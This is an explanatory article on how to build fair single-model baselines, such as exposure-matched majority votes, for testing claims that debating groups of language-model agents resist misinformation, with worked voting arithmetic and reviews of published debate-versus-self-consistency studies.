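# Single-Model Baselines for Testing Claims That Groups of Language-Model Agents Resist Error

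## What a fair comparison between a group and a single model requires

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. In a multi-agent system, several instances of such a model, called agents, work on one task. Each agent has its own prompt, and the agents exchange messages before the group settles on an answer. People build these groups to solve harder problems, to divide labour, and because many expect a group to resist false information better than one model can. This expectation comes from human committees, where a member who has read something untrue may meet an objection from the others. It matters in practice because agents now take in web pages, retrieved documents and one another's output, any of which may be wrong.

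Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, list this robustness among the advantages that earlier researchers have claimed for collaborating agents, and they cite a programming experiment for it. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents write code together and edited one of them to hold a false piece of knowledge, such as a wrong name for the Python function that removes duplicates from a list. The edits had "surprisingly little to no impact" on the team compared with the same team without the edit. This shows that the team was stable, but two of its three coders never had the false knowledge, and their presence alone might have kept the score up without any help from the conversation.

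Comparing the group with one answer from one misled model is also inconclusive. The two differ in the number of answers, the share of answers that come from a model that has seen the false information, and whether the models talk to each other. Any of these differences could explain the gap in scores.

### Sampling, voting and debate

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. The software running the model can either take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, while lowering it favors the most probable ones. A sample is one answer drawn with some randomness, independently of any other answer. Five samples from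 one model on the same arithmetic problem may follow five lines of reasoning and reach two or three different totals.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model with a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled many responses to the same question (40 in the main experiments), and kept only the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with one greedy answer and 74.4% with the vote. Weighting each answer by the probability the model had given it did not improve accuracy further. The method, called self-consistency, works without a second model or any exchange of messages, but a program must be able to tell whether two final answers are the same, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice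 letters.

Multi-agent debate adds an exchange of answers between agents. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which each agent first answers the question alone. The software then copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. In one example, two agents count the gems in a chest that has 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other's solution, the mistaken agent changes its answer to 560, which is still wrong, while the other stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer 595. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents with two rounds of debate. *Beyond Symmetric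 Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) follows the same steps and, on questions with a definite answer, takes a majority vote over the agents' final answers.

A debate therefore begins as a set of independent samples. A majority vote over three agents' answers before the first exchange is the same as self-consistency with three samples. The effect of the discussion is the difference between the debate's result and the result of that kind of vote.

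### Three sources of apparent robustness

An agent or a sample is exposed if its prompt contains the false or misleading passage. A group with one exposed agent can outperform a single exposed model because it has more answers. Random errors in one sample are often absent from the next, so a vote filters some of them out whether or not any prompt contains the passage.

A group can also beat a single model through dilution, the protection that comes only from unexposed answers outnumbering exposed ones in a vote. Two agents that never saw the passage can outvote the one that did without reading anything it wrote.

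The remaining factor is interaction, the effect agents have on one another's answers by talking. An unexposed agent may point out the falsehood and persuade the exposed agent to correct its answer. The exposed agent may also persuade a peer that had been right, so the effect of interaction can be negative. The claim that groups resist misinformation by deliberating is about this effect alone.

Becker and colleagues isolate the interaction effect with an exposure-matched baseline. For every debate among three agents, *k* of which have the false passage, they draw three independent samples from the same model, put the passage into *k* of them, and take the majority answer. The debate and the vote have the same number of voters and the same number of exposed voters, so subtracting the vote's accuracy from the debate's gives the interaction effect.

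### The vote, worked through

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a sample is right 85% of the time without the false passage and 30% of the time with it. These figures are invented, but real passages can lower accuracy by a comparable amount. Becker and colleagues measured losses of 12 to 43 percentage points for a single agent, and larger losses with the most misleading passages.

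With three independent samples, one of them exposed, the majority is right if both unexposed samples are right, which has probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. It is also right if exactly one unexposed sample is right and the exposed sample is too, which adds 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.0765. The sum is 0.799, or about 80%. The same reasoning covers the other cases.

| Exposed samples out of three | Probability of a correct majority | Accuracy |
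|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.85² + 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.30 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.85 × (1 − 0.70²) + 0.15 × 0.30² | 45% |
| 3 | 0.30³ + 3 × 0.30² × 0.70 | 22% |

A single exposed sample scores 30%, and the vote with one exposed member scores 80% without any discussion. If a debating group also scored 80%, an experimenter who compared it with the single exposed model would credit debate with a 50-point gain, even though debate added nothing beyond the vote. If the group scored 76%, debate would have lowered the score by four points, but the group would still look 46 points better than the single model.

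All of the protection in the table comes from diluting the exposed sample with unexposed ones. Going from one exposed sample to three lowers accuracy from 30% to 22%, so extra answers alone do harm here. Replacing two of those three with unexposed samples raises the vote's accuracy from 22% to 80%. Extra answers help only when each one is more likely right than wrong, as in the unexposed case, where three votes raise accuracy from 85% to 94%. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes as a starting point. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added, but it falls if each is right less than half the time.

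The baseline also depends on how many members are exposed. A group with two exposed members that scores 60% does worse in absolute terms than a group with one exposed member that scores 80%. But their matched votes score 45% and 80%, so discussion has added 15 points in the first group and none in the second.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Assuming only two possible answers per question mostly understates how well voting works. With more options, the correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes, because the wrong votes may scatter. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options and samples that are right half the time. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, then among samples that choose either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer, 75% choose the correct one. A false passage can remove this advantage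 by steering every sample exposed to it to the same wrong option.

The larger assumption is that the samples' errors are independent. An accuracy of 85% could mean that the model has an 85% chance on every question, or that it always succeeds on 85% of the questions and always fails on the rest. In the second case, three samples agree every time, and the unexposed vote scores 85% instead of 94%. Real models fall in between. Yu and colleagues point out that even when software draws the samples for each question independently, their correctness is correlated across questions because they all share one model's strengths and gaps.

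A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v* be the variance of one such score. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. If *r* is the average correlation between two voters' errors, the variance of the average becomes *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance of a smaller, fully independent panel, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) does, gives the effective number of independent voters:

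*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three voters with a correlation of *r* = 0 are equivalent to three independent voters. At *r* = 0.25 they are equivalent to two, at *r* = 0.5 to one and a half, and at *r* = 1 to one. Adding voters cannot raise this number above 1/*r*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

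Kohli found a high *r* among nine models from seven companies that judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. Adding similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors.

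Samples from a single model can be at least as repetitive. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that 32 samples reached 96 to 98% of the ceiling for the three model families they tested. By the formula, *r* is then roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and 32 samples are worth about two independent voters. Wrong answers also don't always scatter as they do in the four-option example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On its test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

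The effective number is a statement about variance, and turning it into an accuracy takes another assumption. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats the count of correct votes as roughly normal. With *p* for the accuracy of one voter and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the majority is then right with probability

Φ( (*p* − ½) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₑ) )

Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. With 2.18 effective voters, the normal approximation gives a panel accuracy of about 71%, close to the actual 72.0%. But the approximation can also underestimate how often a majority fails. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes voters that all copy one common answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer independently. For a thousand such voters with an accuracy of 85% and a correlation of 0.1, the normal approximation predicts that the majority will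 fail on about one question in a thousand. Under the copying model it fails on at least 15 in a thousand, because the voters all copy the same answer on one question in ten, and that answer is wrong 15% of the time. *Odds Law* states the general rule that enlarging a committee does not recover the questions on which shared causes make each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

Exposure adds a further problem, because the formula treats all voters alike, while exposed and unexposed samples differ. In the vote with one exposed sample, if the two unexposed samples always agree with each other, they outvote the exposed sample on every question. The vote then scores 85%, up from 80% under independence. With no exposed samples, the same perfect agreement lowers the score from 94% to 85%. Because correlation can raise or lower the baseline, a fair test has to run the vote on real samples from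 the model. A calculated 80% is good enough to show the size of dilution, but it should not be the score that a real debate must beat.

Debate also correlates agents' errors, because the agents read one another's responses. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) use the three-voter form of the formula, 3/(1 + 2*r*), to track how much independence remains as the rounds proceed.

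### What a baseline can match

Researchers usually start with the number of answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that a method which uses many responses needs a baseline that uses as many. Three agents that answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, so the matched vote gets nine samples. Ferreira and colleagues apply the same rule to larger teams, with 15 samples for five agents and 21 for seven. (Authors differ on whether the opening answers count as a round. Their "three rounds" and Du and colleagues' "two rounds of debate" describe the same nine answers.)

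Tokens measure computation more directly, but they can be counted in several ways. Generated tokens are those the models write. Total tokens also include those the models read, and a debating agent reads its peers' answers again in every round. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the two systems wrote nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, hold constant a third quantity, thinking tokens, which are those spent on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. A baseline that meets one of these budgets is compute-matched only in that unit.

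To match exposure, the experimenter puts the false passage into as many of the baseline's samples as the group has exposed agents, or into the same share of them when the baseline has more samples than the group has agents. The number of samples can change the result of the comparison. With the invented accuracies above, three samples with one exposed give a baseline accuracy of 80%. Nine samples with three exposed, which match the nine answers of a full debate, give 90% under the same assumption that samples are independent. A debate that scored 85% would beat the three-sample baseline but lose to the nine-sample one.

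Prompt wording is easy to overlook, but the difference between instructions for a debate and a plain question can change the score by itself. On one set of factual questions, Becker and colleagues found that a single Llama-3.3 agent fell from 64% to 53% when given the debate's system prompt without any debate. A weak baseline prompt can also make a more elaborate method look better than it is. Huang and colleagues re-ran a published self-revision procedure on a task where the model must include a list of given concepts in its writing. Revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they stated the requirement clearly in the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Sampling settings such as temperature also need checking. Becker and colleagues ran their Llama-3.3 debates at a lower temperature than the votes. When they repeated the votes at the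 debates' setting, accuracy changed by at most four points.

A comparison may match one of these quantities and miss another. Becker and colleagues match exposure and the number of voters, but their debates run for at least three turns and use 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the three-sample vote uses 900 to 4,800. Ferreira and colleagues match the number of answers and the spread of temperatures, but their questions include no false passage, so their result concerns interaction in general and is not direct evidence about misinformation. A control called solo revision matches the number of rounds by having each model revise its own answer for as many rounds as the debate lasts, without seeing its peers' answers. This separates the benefit of revising an answer from that of interacting with other models.

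An imperfectly matched comparison can still be informative if the reader knows which side it favours. If a debate uses ten times as many tokens as a vote and still fails to beat it, the extra tokens strengthen the case against the debate. If the debate wins, its advantage may be due to the extra tokens.

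## The first test of debate against an equal number of independent answers

Du and colleagues released their debate experiment in May 2023. The agents were copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of the model then behind ChatGPT, and usually three of them debated for two rounds. Three of the six tasks tested reasoning. In these, the agents evaluated expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, solved GSM8K word problems, and picked strong chess moves, which the chess program Stockfish scored. The other three tested factual accuracy. In these, the agents wrote short biographies of computer scientists, answered questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects), and named legal chess moves. Most tasks had only 100 questions.

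They compared debate with three baselines that used the same model and starting prompt: a single answer, a single agent checking its own answer once (called reflection), and a majority vote over independent answers. They could not run the majority vote on the free-text biographies. The scores below come from the version they presented at the ICML conference in July 2024.

| Task | Single answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
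|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality (Stockfish score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

Debate came first on every task, beating the vote by four to nine points where both have a percentage score. The significance of this lead depends on how many answers went into the vote. According to Huang and colleagues, the vote in the 2023 version used three answers, one per agent. Each debating agent had answered at least twice, so the debate used at least twice as many responses.

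### Counting the responses

In October 2023 Huang and colleagues reran the GSM8K experiment with the same model and prompts. They used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100, to reduce the effect of chance, and ran the vote with three different numbers of independent answers. A debate among three agents uses six responses after one exchange and nine after two.

| Method | Responses | GSM8K accuracy |
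|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Self-consistency | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one exchange | 6 | 83.2% |
| Self-consistency | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two exchanges | 9 | 83.0% |
| Self-consistency | 9 | 88.2% |

The vote over three samples, taken before any agent had read another's answer, already had most of debate's advantage over a single answer. The first exchange put debate 0.7 points above that vote, or about nine of the 1,319 problems, and the second lowered debate's score by 0.2 points. Using the same six extra responses as independent samples raised the vote by 5.7 points. The interaction effect, which is debate's score minus the vote's at the same number of responses, was −2.1 points at six responses and −5.2 at nine. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so chance could plausibly explain the smaller gap but is a poor explanation for the larger one, which amounts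 to about 69 problems.

Huang and colleagues concluded that "debate" was the wrong name for the procedure. They saw it as a way to reach consistency across several responses, much like self-consistency, except that the models vote instead of a program counting the answers. They also asked researchers who propose such methods to report costs. Researchers were slow to do so. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, still lists cost-aware benchmarking as future work.

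The table fits the voting interpretation well. The group scored about the same as three independent samples, as it would if the agents adopted whichever opening answer had the most support. Later responses would then add little, because each agent writes them after reading the others' answers. Du and colleagues had described their agents as relatively "agreeable" and reported a consensus rate of about 89% on GSM8K by the end of the debate.

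Matching totals don't prove a matching mechanism, though. An exchange that repaired thirty answers and spoiled thirty others would leave the score where it was. Du and colleagues also show cases that no vote over the opening answers could produce. Asked for 8+14×15+20−3×26, three agents began with 236, −214 and 210, all wrong, and after one exchange all three gave the correct 160. Even this leaves it unclear whether reading the other answers helped, since the agents might have corrected themselves without them. Settling the matter takes a solo-revision control and a count of how often answers change in each direction. (A mathematical account of why debate resembles voting came later.)

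### A conflicting result at six answers

The 2024 version of the debate paper also contains a matched comparison. Du and colleagues took the majority vote over six answers, the same number that three agents produce in two rounds. They counted the opening answers as the first round, so their "two rounds" correspond to the six-response row in Huang and colleagues' table, not the nine-response row. With the same model, benchmark and number of answers, they found that debate scored 85% and majority voting 81%.

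The difference is four answers out of 100, and each score has a standard error of nearly four points. But debate led again in repeat tests on two more sets of GSM8K problems, 81% to 76% and 84% to 76%. With GPT-4, it led 88% to 84% on MMLU and 56% to 45% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the most demanding comparison, ten agents debating over two rounds, which makes 20 answers, beat a vote among 50 independent answers by four points on each of three tasks. None of these gaps is decisive alone, but all of them favor debate.

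Across Du and colleagues' three GSM8K sets combined, debate solved 250 of 300 problems, or 83.3%, almost exactly the 83.2% that Huang and colleagues measured. The papers disagree about voting, which scored 77.7% for Du and colleagues and 85.3% for Huang and colleagues. Voting over six samples improved on a single answer by four points in the first paper and nearly nine in the second, a difference that chance in which questions were drawn would not easily explain. The cause could be sampling settings, or how each program extracted answers and broke ties. Huang and colleagues' estimate rests on over four times as many problems, which is a reason to prefer it for this model and benchmark. The conflict also shows how much a conclusion about debate can depend on how the baseline is run.

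Voting and debate can use different numbers of tokens even when each produces six answers. On GSM8K, the vote generated 660 tokens per question and the debate 524, so debate had no advantage in tokens there. On chess moves, the vote generated 49 tokens and the debate 200. The vote may have lost on chess partly because its answers contained only a move, while the debating agents wrote more before settling on one.

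Even if Huang and colleagues' result is taken at face value, it covers only one early model on one kind of problem. The problems suited voting because the model was right about three times in four and its answers were numbers. The result gives little guidance for tasks a model usually gets wrong, such as questions about legal chess moves.

It also provides no direct evidence about misinformation. Huang and colleagues, Du and colleagues and the three later studies described below all used clean questions, with no misleading passage in any agent's prompt. On a clean question, identical agents have all read the same thing and can offer each other only their reasoning.

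### Seven question sets and the cost of disagreement

In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023, published at ICML in 2024), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues widened the comparison to seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets were medical, and the others covered everyday reading comprehension (CosmosQA), graduate-level science (GPQA), chess positions, and 50 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (CIAR). Using GPT-3.5, they compared Du and colleagues' debate and two other debate systems with single answers, self-consistency and other methods that combine several samples. They also varied the number of agents, the number of rounds and the prompts.

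No method was best on every dataset. Self-consistency's median score across settings was one to seven points higher than that of Du and colleagues' debate on PubMedQA, MMLU, CosmosQA and CIAR, but one point lower on MedQA and four points lower on chess. The GPQA entry for self-consistency must contain a misprint, since its median is higher than its best score. The budgets were only roughly equal. On CosmosQA, self-consistency cost $7.50 for 500 questions, while the debates cost from $6 to $18.

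Picking the best setting after seeing the results inflates the scores of any method with many settings to try. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each method's settings on other question sets of the same type, medical or non-medical, and tested them on the remaining one. On the medical sets, self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest; both sample several answers without debate. On the non-medical sets, a single agent beat every system except self-consistency and a debate system called Multi-Persona.

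Multi-Persona was also the system most sensitive to its instructions. One agent answers, a second (the "devil") is told to disagree, and a judge decides. The original version's final answers were, on average, less accurate than the first agent's opening answers. Smit and colleagues then added a line telling the agent to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. At 90%, Multi-Persona went from the worst method on MedQA to the best, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt.

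This result is a counterexample to the idea that debate must lose to voting, with two qualifications. The researchers had picked the 90% figure using 376 questions that were themselves part of MedQA, so the final test was not entirely on new material. The setting also worked much less well with Mixtral 8x7B than with GPT-4, and on the trick arithmetic puzzles more disagreement gave better scores. The devil is the closest thing in these studies to a misleading influence, but it was following an instruction to dissent and had not read anything false.

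### Following the budget answer by answer

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, plotted accuracy against budget, up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Debate used six agents over three rounds, or 18 queries, while self-consistency used 20 samples. They tested 100 questions from each of five sets: GSM8K, MATH, university-level theorem problems, commonsense questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several places. Self-consistency was more accurate than the other strategies on four sets and about as accurate on HotpotQA. They found similar trends with several other models, including Mistral-7B and Mixtral.

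Both methods start with six independent answers, so their curves coincide for the first six queries. The curves separate at the seventh query, when the debating agents begin to read one another's answers. From then on, debate gains noticeably less from each additional query than independent answering does. Debate does even worse when the comparison counts total tokens instead of queries.

Wang, Jain and colleagues attribute the slowdown to lost diversity. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, fell with each round of debate. The researchers took this as a sign that groups were settling on wrong answers, but a group that converges on the right answer loses diversity too, so the evidence is ambiguous. The loss of diversity does explain why later responses add little as extra votes.

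They also found that on real questions where the correct answer was not the most common one, drawing more samples made the vote less accurate.

### Nine benchmarks and newer models

By 2025 there were enough debate systems to compare. ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* tested five of them on nine benchmarks, with up to 500 questions each, using GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama 3.1-8B. The figures below are for Du and colleagues' version of debate, run on GPT-4o-mini. "Step by step" means a single answer from a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning. The last two benchmarks are programming tasks, which have no simple final answer to vote on.

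| Benchmark | Single, direct | Single, step by step | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 |
| AGIEval | 63.9 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| HumanEval | 66.7 | 78.1 | – | 68.1 |
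| MBPP | 58.1 | 62.3 | – | 56.9 |

Debate beat self-consistency only on MATH, and it often lost to one step-by-step answer. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the study, extended it to four models, for a total of 36 pairings of model and benchmark. Each debate system made about six model calls per question, yet none did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the pairings. The systems usually beat a direct answer, winning 34 of the 45 comparisons run on GPT-4o-mini, so a researcher who used only that baseline would have reported that debate worked.

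These scores do not cleanly measure the effect of interaction, because Zhang and colleagues kept each system's original prompts. On MMLU, changing the prompt moved the score for a single answer by 15 points, twice the gap between debate and self-consistency. Some failures also had little to do with discussion. AgentVerse scored 5.5% on GSM8K with the small Llama model, which the blog attributes to strict formatting rules that made the debate break down when one reply had an unexpected format. With the same model, another system, ChatEval, beat self-consistency on both GSM8K (81.1% to 79.5%) and AGIEval (57.9% to 42.5%).

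The blog study also counted changed answers, which cannot be determined from Huang and colleagues' totals. Self-consistency corrected many of the errors in single direct answers and rarely overturned a correct one. Multi-Persona and AgentVerse sometimes corrected about as many errors but overturned more correct answers.

The blog post's most favorable results for debate came from mixed teams. On HumanEval, two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Llama 3.1-70B agent scored 77.4%, compared with 68.3% for three GPT-4o-mini agents and 69.5% for three Llama agents. On MMLU, however, replacing one GPT-4o-mini agent with Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered the score from 75.0% to 70.0%. The post compares the mixed teams with one-model teams but not with a vote among the same mixture, so the gains could come from combining models with different strengths, whether or not they debate.

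## Five agents' votes before and after they debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the interaction effect on seven sets of questions by comparing five agents' majority vote on their opening answers with their vote after a debate. They also proposed a mathematical explanation for why the effect is usually small.

Each group's agents were copies of either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, small open models from Alibaba and Meta. They worked on 100 arithmetic expressions, 300 GSM8K word problems, the professional-medicine and formal-logic sections of MMLU, everyday scenes to complete (HellaSwag), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), and pairs of chatbot replies from which they had to pick the more helpful and less harmful one (HH-RLHF). Debates ran for two, three or five rounds after the opening answers, in three layouts. In the decentralized layout, each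 agent reads the latest answers from all the others, as in Du and colleagues' procedure. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of the others' answers. In the centralized layout, a single agent collects the answers and writes the updated response.

| Average accuracy over seven tasks (%) | Single answer | Best debate | Vote on opening answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
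| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The comparison favors debate in two ways. "Best debate" is the highest of nine averages, one for each layout and length, and was picked after the results were in. Debate also uses more compute. The vote counts five answers, while a decentralized debate produces 15 over two rounds and 30 over five. The vote still scored higher, even though a vote with the same compute would have had at least three times as many answers.

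The averages hide a large difference between tasks, however. These are Qwen's scores in the decentralized layout, which gave its best average:

| Task (%) | Single answer | Vote | Debate, 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
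| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 50.7 |

Five copies of Qwen got 99% of arithmetic questions right by vote, but 67% after three rounds of debate. This task alone explains why Qwen's average score is lower with debate than with voting. On the other six tasks, voting averages 73.2% and two-round debate averages 73.4%. Debate's small leads on those tasks are weak evidence that it helps, because each task has at most 300 questions, and a score of 80% on 300 questions has a standard error of more than two percentage points.

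Llama's results support voting more broadly. Its best debate setup, the sparse layout after two rounds, scored below the vote on six of the seven tasks, and the vote would still lead by about two points if arithmetic were excluded. The exception was HH-RLHF, where each question has two options and most scores are near 50%, so neither method did much better than chance. Llama's arithmetic scores also didn't collapse. Its decentralized debates rose from 82% after two rounds to 85% after five, compared with 89% for the vote.

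### Larger models, assigned roles and answer formats

With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and 86.7% on HellaSwag, and the two-round decentralized debate scored almost the same, at 94.0% and 86.3%. When Choi and colleagues used three GPT-4 agents, debate also scored within two points of the vote on all four tasks they tried.

They then gave each agent a role through its prompt. For GSM8K, the five roles were a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. Voting scored 93.7% there, against 89.0% for the best debate. On the medical questions, where the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, voting scored 82.4% and the decentralized debate scored 84.2% after two rounds. Debate beat voting on these questions at every length in both the decentralized and sparse layouts. The largest lead was only five questions out of 272, and the six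 debates used the same questions, so they are not six separate confirmations. Still, discussion might be expected to help on this kind of task, because the agents approach it differently and one that answers wrongly may lack a fact that another can supply.

How the program extracts an answer can matter more than any of this. Choi and colleagues told agents to end each reply with the final answer in a fixed format. They also scored the GSM8K runs with the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' experiment, which can miss a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

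| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Fixed answer format | Older extraction rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 87.1 | 66.2 |
| Vote | 94.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 88.7 | 75.3 |

Debate scores eight points higher under the older rules but five points lower with the fixed format. This may be because agents who read one another's replies start to write in the same style, which a program can parse more reliably. Answer extraction is therefore also a plausible cause of the conflict between Du and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' results at six answers, but the reversal does not settle that dispute because Choi and colleagues used a different model.

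### Belief as a tally

The theory in *Debate or Vote* models an agent as a set of tallies, one for each possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and the agent replies by picking an answer at random with those shares as the probabilities. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose means are the shares, then draws an answer using those probabilities.) After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for each answer it can see, including its own.

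Suppose there are two possible answers and an agent starts with four counts for the correct one and one for the wrong one. Its belief in the correct answer is 4/5, or 0.8. It then reads five answers, three of which are correct. The counts become seven and three, and its belief falls to 0.7. If four of the answers had been correct, its belief would have stayed at 0.8, and if all five had been correct, it would have risen to 0.9.

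If all five agents began with a belief of 0.8, the average number of correct answers is 5 × 0.8 = 4, which leaves the belief where it was. The same holds for any starting point. Let *A* be the agent's total count, *p* its belief in the correct answer, *N* the number of answers it reads, and *C* the number of those that are correct. The new belief is

(*Ap* + *C*) / (*A* + *N*)

If the agents it reads hold the belief *p* on average, the expected value of *C* is *Np*, and the expected new belief is (*Ap* + *Np*)/(*A* + *N*) = *p*. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. An agent switches to the right answer in some debates and away from it in others, and in this model the two effects balance on average.

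The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents that read only their own previous answers also meet it, so solo revision is as neutral as debate in this model. Agents arranged in a line or a ring can violate the condition after the first round, because they have read different answers.

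Choi and colleagues prove a version of Condorcet's jury theorem in which the correct answer can have a probability below one half, as long as it is more probable than each of the others. Their lower bound on the vote's accuracy is loose for small groups. For five agents with a belief of 0.8 in the correct answer and two possible answers, the bound is 59%, while the exact figure is 94%. A vote taken before the debate is more accurate than the average agent, and the debate does not then raise the agents' average accuracy.

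A vote taken after a debate can be less accurate than one taken before, even though the martingale property keeps the average belief the same. The accuracy of a majority also depends on whether agents make their mistakes together. Once all five have added the same answers to their tallies, an unlucky opening round lowers every belief at once. In the example with five beliefs of 0.8, the average is still 0.8 after one round, but the chance of a correct majority falls from 94% to 92%.

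Qwen's results on the two mathematical tasks show a similar pattern from the second round on. Choi and colleagues recorded the average accuracy of individual agents as well as the group's score:

| Qwen2.5-7B, decentralized (%) | Single answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, average agent | 81.4 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| Arithmetic, group vote | 99.0 | – | 76.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
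| GSM8K, average agent | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K, group vote | 94.0 | – | 88.7 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Between the second and third rounds of debate, the agents' average accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 48.8%, while the accuracy of their vote fell nine points. On GSM8K, average accuracy barely changed between rounds two and five, but the vote's accuracy fell more than five points.

The table's round-1 average for arithmetic fits the theory badly. Choi and colleagues describe the averages as essentially flat, but their record begins at round 1, apparently after the first exchange. Single answers to the same arithmetic questions were right 81% of the time, so the first exchange seems to have lowered the average agent's accuracy by 27 points, whereas a martingale has no expected loss at any step. If round 1 instead means the opening answers, then the debaters began far below the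 single answers, and the vote and the debate started from different levels of accuracy. The cause is unclear, but it may be the cap of 512 tokens per reply, since an agent that comments on its peers before recalculating may run out of space before it states an answer. On the five other tasks, Qwen's round-1 average was within two points of its single answers, as the theory predicts.

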